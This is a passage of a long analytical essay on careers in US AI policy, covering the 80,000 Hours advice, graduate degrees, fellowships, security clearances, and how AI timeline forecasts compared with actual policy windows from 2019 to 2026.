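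Some people who know Washington are more hopeful. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, a forum post drawing on talks by about a dozen policy professionals, concludes that enormous impact through US policy is "not even very rare" among effective altruists. The evidence is anecdotal, and people whose careers went well are more likely to be invited to speak. The post also counts successes over whole careers and in any area of policy, a much easier standard to meet than influencing one decision about AI.

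### Whether the payoff is large enough, and good

With a 1 in 320 chance of success, the gamble beats an ordinary useful career only if success does more than 320 times as much good. 80,000 Hours said that the impact could be "very large indeed" but never estimated it. Someone who thinks that good AI policy could prevent a catastrophe for humanity will easily believe that success would do that much good, but a reader who doubts that, or who distrusts arguments that multiply tiny chances by huge stakes, has little reason to accept the gamble.

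The same dispute arose when Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in 2022. One supporter argued that the campaign was worth it even if its chance of success was below 1%, because a pandemic prevention plan could save trillions of dollars and millions of lives. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* rejects the arguments for electing Flynn and recommends influencing officials who already hold office. Its objection to elected office would not apply to most of the 2019 advice, since congressional aides and civil servants influence elected officials as part of their work.

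The multiplication so far treats bad judgement as harmless, which leaves out Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty. In the example, 1 person in 160 reaches a turning point with the power to affect it. If 60% of those people choose well and the rest do equally large harm, the expected value is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 160, or 1/800 of the full benefit. With an even split, it is zero. Foresight is therefore the most important condition, because a person who lacks it would do better to have no influence on the decision.

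80,000 Hours also warned that officials could do harm by pushing for a bad policy, leaking confidential information or damaging other people's reputations. If an official belongs to a small community such as effective altruism, their bad conduct can make it harder for other members to work with government. The main advice was to be thoughtful and honest and to avoid any scheming. In its newer guide, 80,000 Hours rates the risk of doing harm by accident as higher in government than in most other AI governance careers.

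### One person's odds and a funder's

A funder who supports hundreds of people faces better odds than any of them. If 200 people each have an independent chance of 1 in 320, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (319/320)²⁰⁰, or about 47%. But they share some of the risk, because in the example there is a 1 in 2 chance that the decision is not a turning point that policy can affect, and in that case nobody succeeds. This lowers the funder's chance to about 36%, and supporting more people can't raise it above 50%. A funder can reduce other risks by supporting people in different offices and in both parties, which one person can't do.

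The strategy can therefore succeed for the group while nearly everyone who follows it has no effect on AI. This is no objection for someone who cares only about the total good done, whoever does it, though such a person should still consider how many others are already trying. But the individual, unlike the funder, also has to accept low pay and often very long hours, up to 80 a week for people who want to rise quickly. 80,000 Hours advised people to consider something else if the likelihood of a small impact would demotivate them.

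For most people, then, the likely reward is what the rest of the career offers. 80,000 Hours thought that many of the same jobs would let a person work on biological risks or on preventing a war between great powers, and that skills such as management would be useful elsewhere. That helps people with broad interests more than those who care mainly about AI, because people who want to rise in government usually spend most of their time on other subjects, and some of what they learn there doesn't transfer. The choice also depends on what a person gives up, since someone who could have done good technical safety research gives up more than someone who would otherwise have practised corporate law.

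### Why a company job came first

80,000 Hours preferred policy jobs at the leading AI companies, among which it included Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. It argued that these companies would matter more than the government to the development of AI in the near term. They had fewer senior people, so each probably had more influence. Staff could also learn more about AI and would spend less time on unrelated work to get promoted. 80,000 Hours expected that moving from a company into government later would be relatively easy.

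The point about knowledge has held up well. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI still said the most current expertise was outside government. The point about influence is weaker. Companies have a stake in the rules, and 80,000 Hours did not weigh that against their policy staff's closeness to the technology. It also thought that, within AI policy, governments were more neglected than companies, which would normally be a reason for the next person to work in government.

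The ranking also affects the estimate of 200 entrants. If the strongest candidates go to companies first, those who start in government will be weaker on average, and fewer than one in ten may reach a senior post. The strongest can still move into government later if they want to leave their company by then and the administration at the time wants people from it.

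## How credentials, clearances and contacts are gained, and how long they take

80,000 Hours ranked seven ways to start a career in US AI policy, though it called the order highly uncertain. From first to last, they were a job at a leading AI company, a fellowship with a government placement, postgraduate research on AI policy, work at a think tank, work in a congressional office, a prestigious degree followed by a federal job, and contract work for a government research agency. The routes overlap because many fellowships and think tank jobs require a graduate degree.

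Credentials matter in Washington largely because the policy world is so big that officials often deal with a contact's colleague whom they have never met, and they make snap judgements. They can recognise a well-known university at once. One person told 80,000 Hours that when officials learn that a colleague went to Yale Law School, they sometimes joke awkwardly that the colleague will probably be their boss one day.

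Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had degrees from the Ivy League, a group of eight old and selective universities, according to 80,000 Hours. Only a tiny share of Americans have such a degree. But the figure doesn't show how much the degree itself helped, since people who get into these universities are usually able and ambitious and might have risen anyway. Most of the staff had no Ivy League degree, and 80,000 Hours says strong networks and proven expertise can sometimes substitute for formal credentials.

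### Graduate degrees

The federal government grades most of its office jobs on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15, just below the Senior Executive Service (SES). A graduate degree lets a newcomer start at a higher grade. The degree lengths and grades below come from *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a forum guide based on several years of policy work in Washington and conversations with more than two dozen professionals.

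| Qualification | Usual full-time length | Federal starting grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | GS-5 |
| Policy or security studies master's | 2 years | GS-9 |
| Machine learning or other technical master's | 2 years, with a heavier workload | GS-9 |
| Law degree | 3 years | GS-9 |
| Doctorate | 5 to 6 years | GS-11 |

Judged by starting grade alone, the longer degrees are not worth the extra time. A law student studies for a year longer than a policy student and starts at the same grade. A doctorate takes at least three years longer than a master's and raises the starting grade by only one step, from GS-9 to GS-11, since most professional jobs skip GS-10. Federal rules generally require a year in one grade before promotion to the next, so someone with a master's could reach GS-11 after a year at work and GS-13 after three, about when a doctoral student of the same age would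 finish.

The longer degrees have other advantages. A law degree qualifies someone to be a government lawyer and provides a well-paid alternative to policy. It also seems to be associated with better odds of reaching the SES, judging by the personnel records described earlier. But 80,000 Hours recommended only Yale, Harvard or possibly another of the top six law schools, and most applicants can't get into those. Doctorates are common among programme managers at DARPA and IARPA, and most staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have a technical doctorate or something similar.

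The forum guide recommends a policy master's for most people who are sure they want to work in policy. A public policy degree usually includes economics and statistics and focuses on domestic issues, while security studies suits someone aiming for the Department of Defense. The top programmes accept 15% to 50% of applicants. Listed tuition is roughly $31,000 to $66,000 a year, but many students pay much less, and Princeton's policy school covers tuition for everyone it admits.

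Where someone studies matters as much as the subject. At the main Washington schools, such as Georgetown and Johns Hopkins, most of the teachers hold or have held policy jobs, and evening classes allow students to work in a government office or think tank during the day. Students can therefore graduate with work experience and contacts. A more theoretical degree in international relations takes just as long but doesn't usually lead directly to policy work.

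The process also takes longer than two years. The guide advises most people to work for one to three years before graduate school, partly to find out whether they like policy. Someone who leaves college at 22 and follows this advice gets a first GS-9 job between 25 and 27.

The advisers disagree about technical degrees. 80,000 Hours put a machine learning master's from a top-ten computer science department on the same list as a Yale law degree. The forum guide doesn't generally recommend technical degrees to people who want to work in policy, because the courses are demanding and do little to prepare them for that work. In AI policy, 80,000 Hours has the better case, since very few senior officials can judge technical claims. 80,000 Hours heard of staff with science backgrounds who became responsible for important issues outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew the most about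 anything scientific. That gives technical graduates influence early on, sometimes over subjects they know little about.

A graduate degree isn't strictly necessary, even at the top of the scale. At GS-15, 42.5% of federal employees have only an undergraduate degree, 31.7% have a master's or equivalent, and 14.2% have a doctorate. But these figures cover every kind of federal work. At the Office of Management and Budget, which has unusual influence over policy, almost 90% of staff have a graduate degree.

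### Congressional offices

Congress is the easiest place to start without a graduate degree. The forum guide cites a survey of House and Senate staff in Washington in which 39% had only a bachelor's degree, 38% had a graduate degree, and the rest did not say.

The usual first step is an internship in the personal office of a member of Congress, where interns answer the phone, give tours and sort letters from voters. They learn how an office makes decisions and meet the people who hire for the next paid vacancy, though they learn almost nothing about AI. A junior staffer can then take on a few policy subjects and, with several years' experience, reach a mid-level job. For AI policy, 80,000 Hours suggests starting with a member who is active on the subject and moving later to a committee.

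80,000 Hours generally preferred this route to a graduate-entry job in a federal agency, because it thought people would learn more and make better connections. It particularly recommended interning during or after a master's.

The weakness of this route is that it depends heavily on other people's elections. Congressional jobs are almost always partisan, and staff rarely switch parties later. When a member loses a seat, the staff lose their jobs, and when a party loses its majority, its committee staff lose much of their influence over which bills pass. Personal offices are also small, so someone hired for their interest in technology may spend most of the week on farming or veterans' benefits.

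### Fellowships

Newcomers have few contacts, and federal agencies can take months to reply to an application. Fellowships help with both problems. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a fellowship for people with science doctorates or engineering master's degrees. TechCongress places technology professionals in congressional offices and has a ten-month version for people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours recommended both, along with the newer Horizon fellowship.

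The 2019 advice also recommended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government ran itself. Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Talks to the Washington Post* (2025) describes the programme as giving recent graduate students two years of full-time work in an agency, with pay, benefits, training and a mentor. It had brought thousands of people into government since 1977. Its great advantage was that an agency could move a fellow into a lasting job at the end, whereas a fellow on an outside programme has to find the next job during the placement.

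A fellowship seldom saves the time needed for a degree. The AAAS and Presidential Management programmes both required an advanced degree, so their fellows had usually spent two to six years in graduate school first. Men also needed to have registered at 18 with the Selective Service System, the government's list for a possible military draft, and those who hadn't could still be ineligible a decade later.

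### Think tanks and contract work

A junior think tank researcher spends a year or two helping to write reports, and gains publications, a specialism and contacts in government. 80,000 Hours thinks these jobs are particularly good preparation for working in Congress or the executive branch. Some are open to people with a bachelor's degree, but there are few of them and many applicants.

The qualifications for senior research posts at think tanks depend on the age of the think tank. The forum guide quotes a 2017 comparison by the political scientist Daniel Drezner of scholars at a representative group of think tanks. Doctorates were held by 53% of scholars at those founded before 1960, 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980, and 13% at younger ones. Many think tanks treat a master's degree plus several years in government as roughly equal to a doctorate, so a former official can enter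 at a level that a researcher would need many years of study to reach.

Contract work leads to a narrower set of jobs. DARPA and IARPA hire contractors for Systems Engineering and Technical Assistance, which means helping the agencies' programme managers run research projects. 80,000 Hours described these posts as a common stepping stone to becoming a programme manager, who often oversees more than $10 million of research a year. It did not say how long the move usually takes. Since many programme managers have doctorates, a contractor without one may have to wait a long time. The route makes most sense for a scientist who wants to decide which AI research the government funds, and less sense for someone who wants to write rules for AI companies.

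80,000 Hours advised against joining the military as a way into AI policy, because officers have many ranks to climb and at first do nothing related to AI. People who had already served were in a better position, especially graduates of an elite military academy and officers at the rank of captain or above.

### Contacts and patrons

Employers fill many policy jobs without advertising them, by hiring people they know or people a trusted contact recommends. Finding a job therefore involves meeting people, and 80,000 Hours says 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings isn't unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington. A newcomer can hold that many meetings in a couple of months, but it takes much longer to do enough good work that those people will risk their reputations on a recommendation.

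Experienced officials regularly suggested a more ambitious strategy to 80,000 Hours, in which a newcomer finds someone who is rising quickly and might become the most senior official in the field, works closely with them, wins their trust and becomes indispensable. The officials thought that this strategy, done well and with some luck, could lead to a large impact faster than almost any other.

Becoming indispensable to a rising official is a plausible way to advance quickly, since a new cabinet secretary or agency head brings in trusted people and can promote a protégé several grades at once. But the advice to do this came from people who were still in government, and people whose patrons' careers had stalled were much less likely to be available for interview. It is hard to pick the right patron in advance, and a protégé who picks wrongly may have spent years on a relationship of little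 use elsewhere. The protégé also has to work on the patron's priorities, which may not include AI.

### The security clearance

A person can't seek a security clearance alone, which sets it apart from the other kinds of career capital. Only a federal agency can start the process, and it does so for a particular job, normally after making a conditional offer (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). A contractor's employee also needs a government sponsor. With rare exceptions, applicants must be US citizens.

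The three levels of security clearance are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with stricter rules for intelligence sources and certain special programmes. Most White House jobs require a clearance, as do many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. A clearance makes its holder eligible to see classified information, but only what they need for their work. Think tank researchers can qualify if an agency needs their help with classified work, because the government's guidelines, *SEAD 4*, also apply to consultants, experts and grantees.

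The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. After an initial screening, investigators check the answers against records and interviews. An official called an adjudicator then uses 13 guidelines to decide whether the person is eligible. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) lists the guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph test. Anyone approved enters continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records for new problems.

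Very little in a person's past leads to automatic rejection. Adjudicators look at how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and whether they have changed. Current illegal drug use is one of the few things that rule an applicant out by law. Leaving out or misstating information is itself a serious breach, and can lead to a refusal even when the hidden fact might not have. 80,000 Hours warned that drug use in the previous five years, dual citizenship and many close friendships with foreigners could all cause difficulty. The last is awkward for effective altruists, whose movement is international. 80,000 Hours told readers to keep records of their addresses and foreign travel for the past ten years, which is about the only part of the process they can prepare before getting an offer.

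#### How long a clearance takes

In 2019, when the advice first appeared, a Top Secret clearance took an average of 305 days, according to Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) figures reported by ExecutiveGov. DCSA now conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) contains the latest government-wide figures, and ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports DCSA's figures for employees of defence contractors.

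| Measure, from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA average, 2019 | 163 days | 305 days |
| DCSA, most cases, third quarter of 2020 | 89 days | 135 days |
| All agencies, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Defence contractors, all cases, April to June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |

The two figures for 2026 differ partly because they cover different people and partly because the older method drops the slowest tenth of cases. From April to June 2026, the investigation stage for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret access, averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days, before an adjudicator had made any decision. An applicant with a complicated history abroad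 should probably plan for a wait of about that length.

The older statistics also need caution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked timeliness data from the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reported that 86% of the figures analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of what agencies told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait, so the sharp improvement in 2020 may have been smaller than it looked. GAO also found that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose between 2022 and 2025. They then fell on the government-wide measure, from 220 days in summer 2025 to 148 in early 2026.

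Many people can start work before the process ends. About 80% of workers who go through some kind of vetting begin after a preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary check usually takes less than a month. Clearances still delay hiring, however. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for a clearance in September 2026.

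#### When the holder leaves government

A person who leaves for a job that doesn't involve classified work loses access to classified information at once. The clearance becomes inactive, but the finding of eligibility remains valid for a set period, and a new sponsor can use it. Under the current vetting reforms, someone who has been away from government for more than five years goes through initial vetting again. A political appointee who leaves when the other party wins the presidency can therefore return fairly easily after four years, but has to repeat initial vetting after eight.

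Moving between government jobs is quicker. Agencies must normally accept one another's clearances, and within the defence department the transfer takes about two days. The Congressional Research Service found it difficult to tell how often agencies follow the rule.

### Three people who start in January 2019

Three hypothetical college graduates, each with a couple of years' work experience, read the advice in January 2019. One applies to law school, another applies to a two-year policy master's, and the third becomes an intern in a congressional office that month. The table shows where they might be in October 2023, when President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and in January 2025, when he left office.

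Suppose everything goes well, and both students get in on their first attempt and begin in September 2019. After graduating in May, each needs about five months to find a federal job and pass the vetting, then starts at GS-9 and gets every promotion on the earliest date allowed. Congress has no set timetable for promotions, so the intern's progress is an estimate based on the forum guide's "several years" to a mid-level job.

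| Route | First government job | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | October 2022, GS-9 | One year in, just reaching GS-11 | GS-12 |
| Policy master's | October 2021, GS-9 | Two years in, just reaching GS-12 | GS-13 |
| Congressional office | January 2019, intern | Mid-level policy aide to a member, or junior committee staff | Senior policy aide or established committee staff |

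None of them is senior when the executive order comes out. The policy graduate might draft part of it, or more likely part of an agency's response, but several layers of superiors would change the draft. The lawyer has barely learned the job. The aide has nearly five years' experience and may well brief a member of Congress on AI, but the White House, not Congress, issues the order.

Fifteen months later, the aide's position depended mainly on party. In January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so a Republican aide had a chance to shape legislation or join the administration, while a Democratic aide's party controlled none of the three. The two civil servants belonged to no party and would ordinarily stay in their posts.

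The policy graduate could reach GS-15 in October 2026 at the earliest, and the lawyer in October 2027, but promotion to the last two grades usually depends on a vacancy. If they joined the SES after the average of about 22 years' service, they would do so in 2043 and 2044 respectively. A reader who already had a doctorate, a law degree or ten years of relevant work in January 2019 could have started much higher, and would have had a far better chance of being senior by 2023.

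Luck could speed up any of the three. The aide might work for a member who becomes a committee chair, or the policy graduate might impress an official who moves to the White House. But a failed application or a slow clearance could just as easily add a year, and the table doesn't include either delay.

### Entry routes that have closed

On 19 February 2025, President Trump signed an order to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *‘Salting the earth’* (2025) said the move reflected a wish to make the federal bureaucracy impossible to rebuild. The administration described its aim more neutrally in the order's title, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". It wanted a smaller civil service, and so had less use for a scheme to recruit future leaders.

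By March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). OPM formally ended the program on 11 August 2025 with *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program*. It also cut the fellowship from two years to one, and gave current fellows who had already served a year until December to complete the requirements and convert to other federal jobs.

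Timing would have mattered a great deal to the people in the example. If the policy graduate had become a fellow in October 2021, the two years would have ended in October 2023, and a permanent job would have followed. The lawyer's fellowship would have ended in October 2024, four months before the order. Someone who had started law school a year later would still have been a fellow when the order was issued.

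The administration kept two other programmes, for interns and recent graduates, as FEDmanager's *Programs to Develop and Attract Federal Talent Cut* reported. But it closed the Federal Executive Institute, which had trained senior civil servants since the 1960s. Congressional offices hire their own staff, so the order did not affect that route.

The loss mostly affects people with new master's and law degrees, who could use the fellowship to go directly from university into an agency. In its newer guide, 80,000 Hours still cites the fellowship as an example of a way into the White House, although nobody can now apply for it. The guide also advises against low-level civil service jobs as a first step, because rising from them usually takes so long.

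## When advanced AI was expected, and when the policy decisions came

80,000 Hours told readers they would need influence by the time AI had advanced enough for governments to face the main policy decisions. This assumes that progress in AI determines when governments make those decisions. But a government can make them decades before AI transforms anything, or make them too late. A career plan therefore depends on both when transformative AI arrives and when governments decide how to treat it.

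A policy window is political scientists' term for a short period when a government is unusually ready to act. Roughly, a window opens when people in power see a problem, somebody has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. A popular product or a public scare may be enough to open one before the technology is finished.

80,000 Hours did acknowledge that decisions made today could shape the conditions in which advanced AI is later built, and that by the time a policy trap is obvious, it is often too late to avoid it. But it never estimated when the policy decisions would come. The article's only numerical forecast, in a footnote, is about the technology.

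### What forecasters expected around 2019

In that footnote, 80,000 Hours reported that experts expected the full automation of all human jobs "later this century or beyond", with a median estimate of 122 years. It cited the estimate to compare AI with climate change, not to tell readers how long they had, but anyone who took it as a guide would have seen no reason to hurry.

The number comes from a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey team averaged the probabilities that respondents gave for each future year, and the average reached 50% after 122 years, in 2138. Other respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average reached 50% after 45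 years, in 2061.

The respondents put full automation 77 years after high-level machine intelligence, and it is hard to see how both answers could be right. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job, and everyone else's. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible.

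The wording probably made most of the difference, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. People who got the occupations question had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. If rewording the question can move the answer by 77 years, neither date is very reliable. Answers also varied by region, with Asian respondents expecting high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

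Open Philanthropy had distrusted such surveys from the start. Karnofsky, who led the organization, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that respondents gave "essentially off-the-cuff" answers, which could be wrong in either direction. The dates might be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to take part, or too late if respondents projected past progress forward without allowing for all the new money and people. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends who were junior AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

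Karnofsky concluded that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. He was only moderately sure of the 10%, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later called its view "very contentious". The forecast also used a lower bar than the survey questions, because AI could count as transformative if it did most jobs or greatly sped up one important branch of science, even if it didn't match people at everything.

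Another survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), came out in the same month as the 80,000 Hours article. It asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do given shares of paid human work. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, or by about 2043, and 99% of them within 50 years. People at the conference on human-level AI expected this sooner than the others did.

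Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed forecast in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons that ranged from what a human brain does in a lifetime to what evolution did over the history of animal life. Cotra then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, as chips became cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. The median estimate was about 2050.

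These forecasts suggested that someone starting a government career in 2019 would probably have time to reach a senior position before advanced AI arrived. A civil servant who rose at the average speed would reach the Senior Executive Service in the early 2040s, several years before Cotra's median and about twenty years before the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence. But Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would exist by 2036, several years before that civil servant would reach the Senior Executive Service.

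### How the forecasts moved

Other researchers repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results side by side.

| Survey year | All tasks: 10% chance | All tasks: 50% chance | All occupations: 10% chance | All occupations: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

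The 50% date for all tasks hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which was released in between the last two. The 10% dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents did not think a very early arrival had become more likely. Cotra had already moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022. In 2023, the year of President Biden's executive order, these forecasts still put the 50% date 17 to 24 years away.

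Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much closer since then. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen cited Metaculus, a forecasting site where users' median date for artificial general intelligence was June 2033. They wrote that Open Philanthropy's old 10% estimate had felt very bold in 2016, but that some of the organization's early views now looked accurate or even conservative.

By late 2026, some of the best evidence on the speed of progress came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gave new results for public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person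 about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, while a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The shortest prominent forecasts now point to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Until recently, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the group's shortest timelines, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50%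 chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

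The main reason to doubt the earliest dates forecast for advanced AI is that models still fall short on work that needs judgement. Faisal reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. But they rated the best model "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

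Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with companies' internal data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

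Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had also expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. A forecast of 2027 may well be too early, but the 2026 evidence gives little reason to return to 2061.

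In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months of new evidence. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for choosing between a two-year and a three-year degree. The latest forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. A government could, so the date when advanced AI arrives depends partly on policy decisions.

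### From ChatGPT to the executive order

The policy decisions began to come while most forecasters still thought transformative AI was decades away.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Harris meets the heads of four leading AI companies at the White House |
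| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, tells a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company leaders sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 21 June 2023 | Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer launches a framework for AI legislation |
| 21 July 2023 | President Biden announces voluntary safety commitments by seven companies |
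| 13 September 2023 | Schumer holds the first of nine closed forums on AI for senators |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order on AI |

The extinction statement, from the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, but it mattered because its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. After that, an official who raised the subject in a meeting no longer risked looking eccentric. Less than two months later, President Biden called for "new laws, regulations, and oversight".

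Schumer's forums brought senators together with company heads, critics and researchers, in place of some of the usual committee hearings. They led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but not to a comprehensive law. The executive order had more immediate effect. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high computing threshold, and to share their safety test results. It also gave over 50 federal bodies more than 100 tasks, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Many were due within a year, so the agencies almost immediately needed people who understood AI.

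### Under five years

Someone who acted on the advice in January 2019 had three years and ten months before ChatGPT, and four years and nine months before the order. The export controls on advanced chips came earlier than both, in October 2022. A reader who accepted the 2016 survey's date of 2061 for transformative AI and planned sensibly around it could still have been a junior official when the government first acted on a large scale, even if that date turns out to be right.

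80,000 Hours' own plan was more likely to fit the timing of the decisions. Its five years for building a network of people in AI policy ended just after the order. Working up slowly through the civil service fitted badly, but a fellowship, a think tank job or a few years in a congressional office could put somebody near the decisions by 2023. People already established in security or technology policy in 2019 had better prospects still, and some of them were in the White House by 2023.

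The same dates also support preparing early. Only eleven months passed between ChatGPT and the order. Nobody who waited for ChatGPT before applying to graduate school could have finished in time, and a slow security clearance could have taken most of the eleven months. The 2019 readers had too little time to become senior, but people who started after ChatGPT came out could not even have qualified for many of the jobs in time. The mistake was to plan around forecasts about the technology, when the policy decisions were likely to come sooner and were even harder to predict.

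### One window among several

The year 2023 can also be read as less important than it seemed at the time, because it was only one of several chances to shape policy. Congress passed no broad law on AI that year. The order could do only what a president can do without Congress, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Someone who was too junior in 2023 missed the chance to help with an important document but would have later chances to influence how the government treats advanced AI.

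The government's actions in June 2026 are the best evidence for this reading. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

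By taking two models off the market, the Commerce Department used federal power over AI companies more forcefully than the government had in 2023, when Biden's order made companies report on their models. Muehlhauser had included licences for the most capable models in his list of tentative ideas in April 2023, and Altman had proposed them to the Senate a month later. Three years later, the government had something close to a licensing system without a licensing law.

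Including this makes the patient strategy look better. By June 2026, nearly seven and a half years had passed for a reader who started in January 2019. On the fastest schedule, the policy graduate from the earlier example would be at GS-14, one grade below the top of the ordinary scale. 80,000 Hours had also listed a relevant office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

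It is unclear how much such a person could have done there. The Commerce Department's action was over in 19 days, which left little time for anyone outside the small group handling it to contribute. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't easily tell who shaped it or whether anyone with a long-standing concern about AI risk was involved. The 2026 decisions were also made under a different president with different advisers, so experience gained under Biden may have counted for little or even been a handicap.

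The argument from several windows is also weaker for people who start now. Readers of the 2019 advice could miss the decisions of 2023 and still be in post for those of 2026 because transformative AI had not arrived in between. A student who begins a two-year policy master's in September 2027 will finish in 2029, and the most important decisions may come before then if Lifland and colleagues are right. But if Naam is right about how slowly AI is improving at real work, there may be several more windows, and the degree could still be worth the time.

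## What a year of preparation costs when time may run out

However unreliable the forecasts are, a student can work out how much a degree would have to add to make up for the time it takes. In the summer of 2022, two people on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how much is lost by waiting and got quite different answers.

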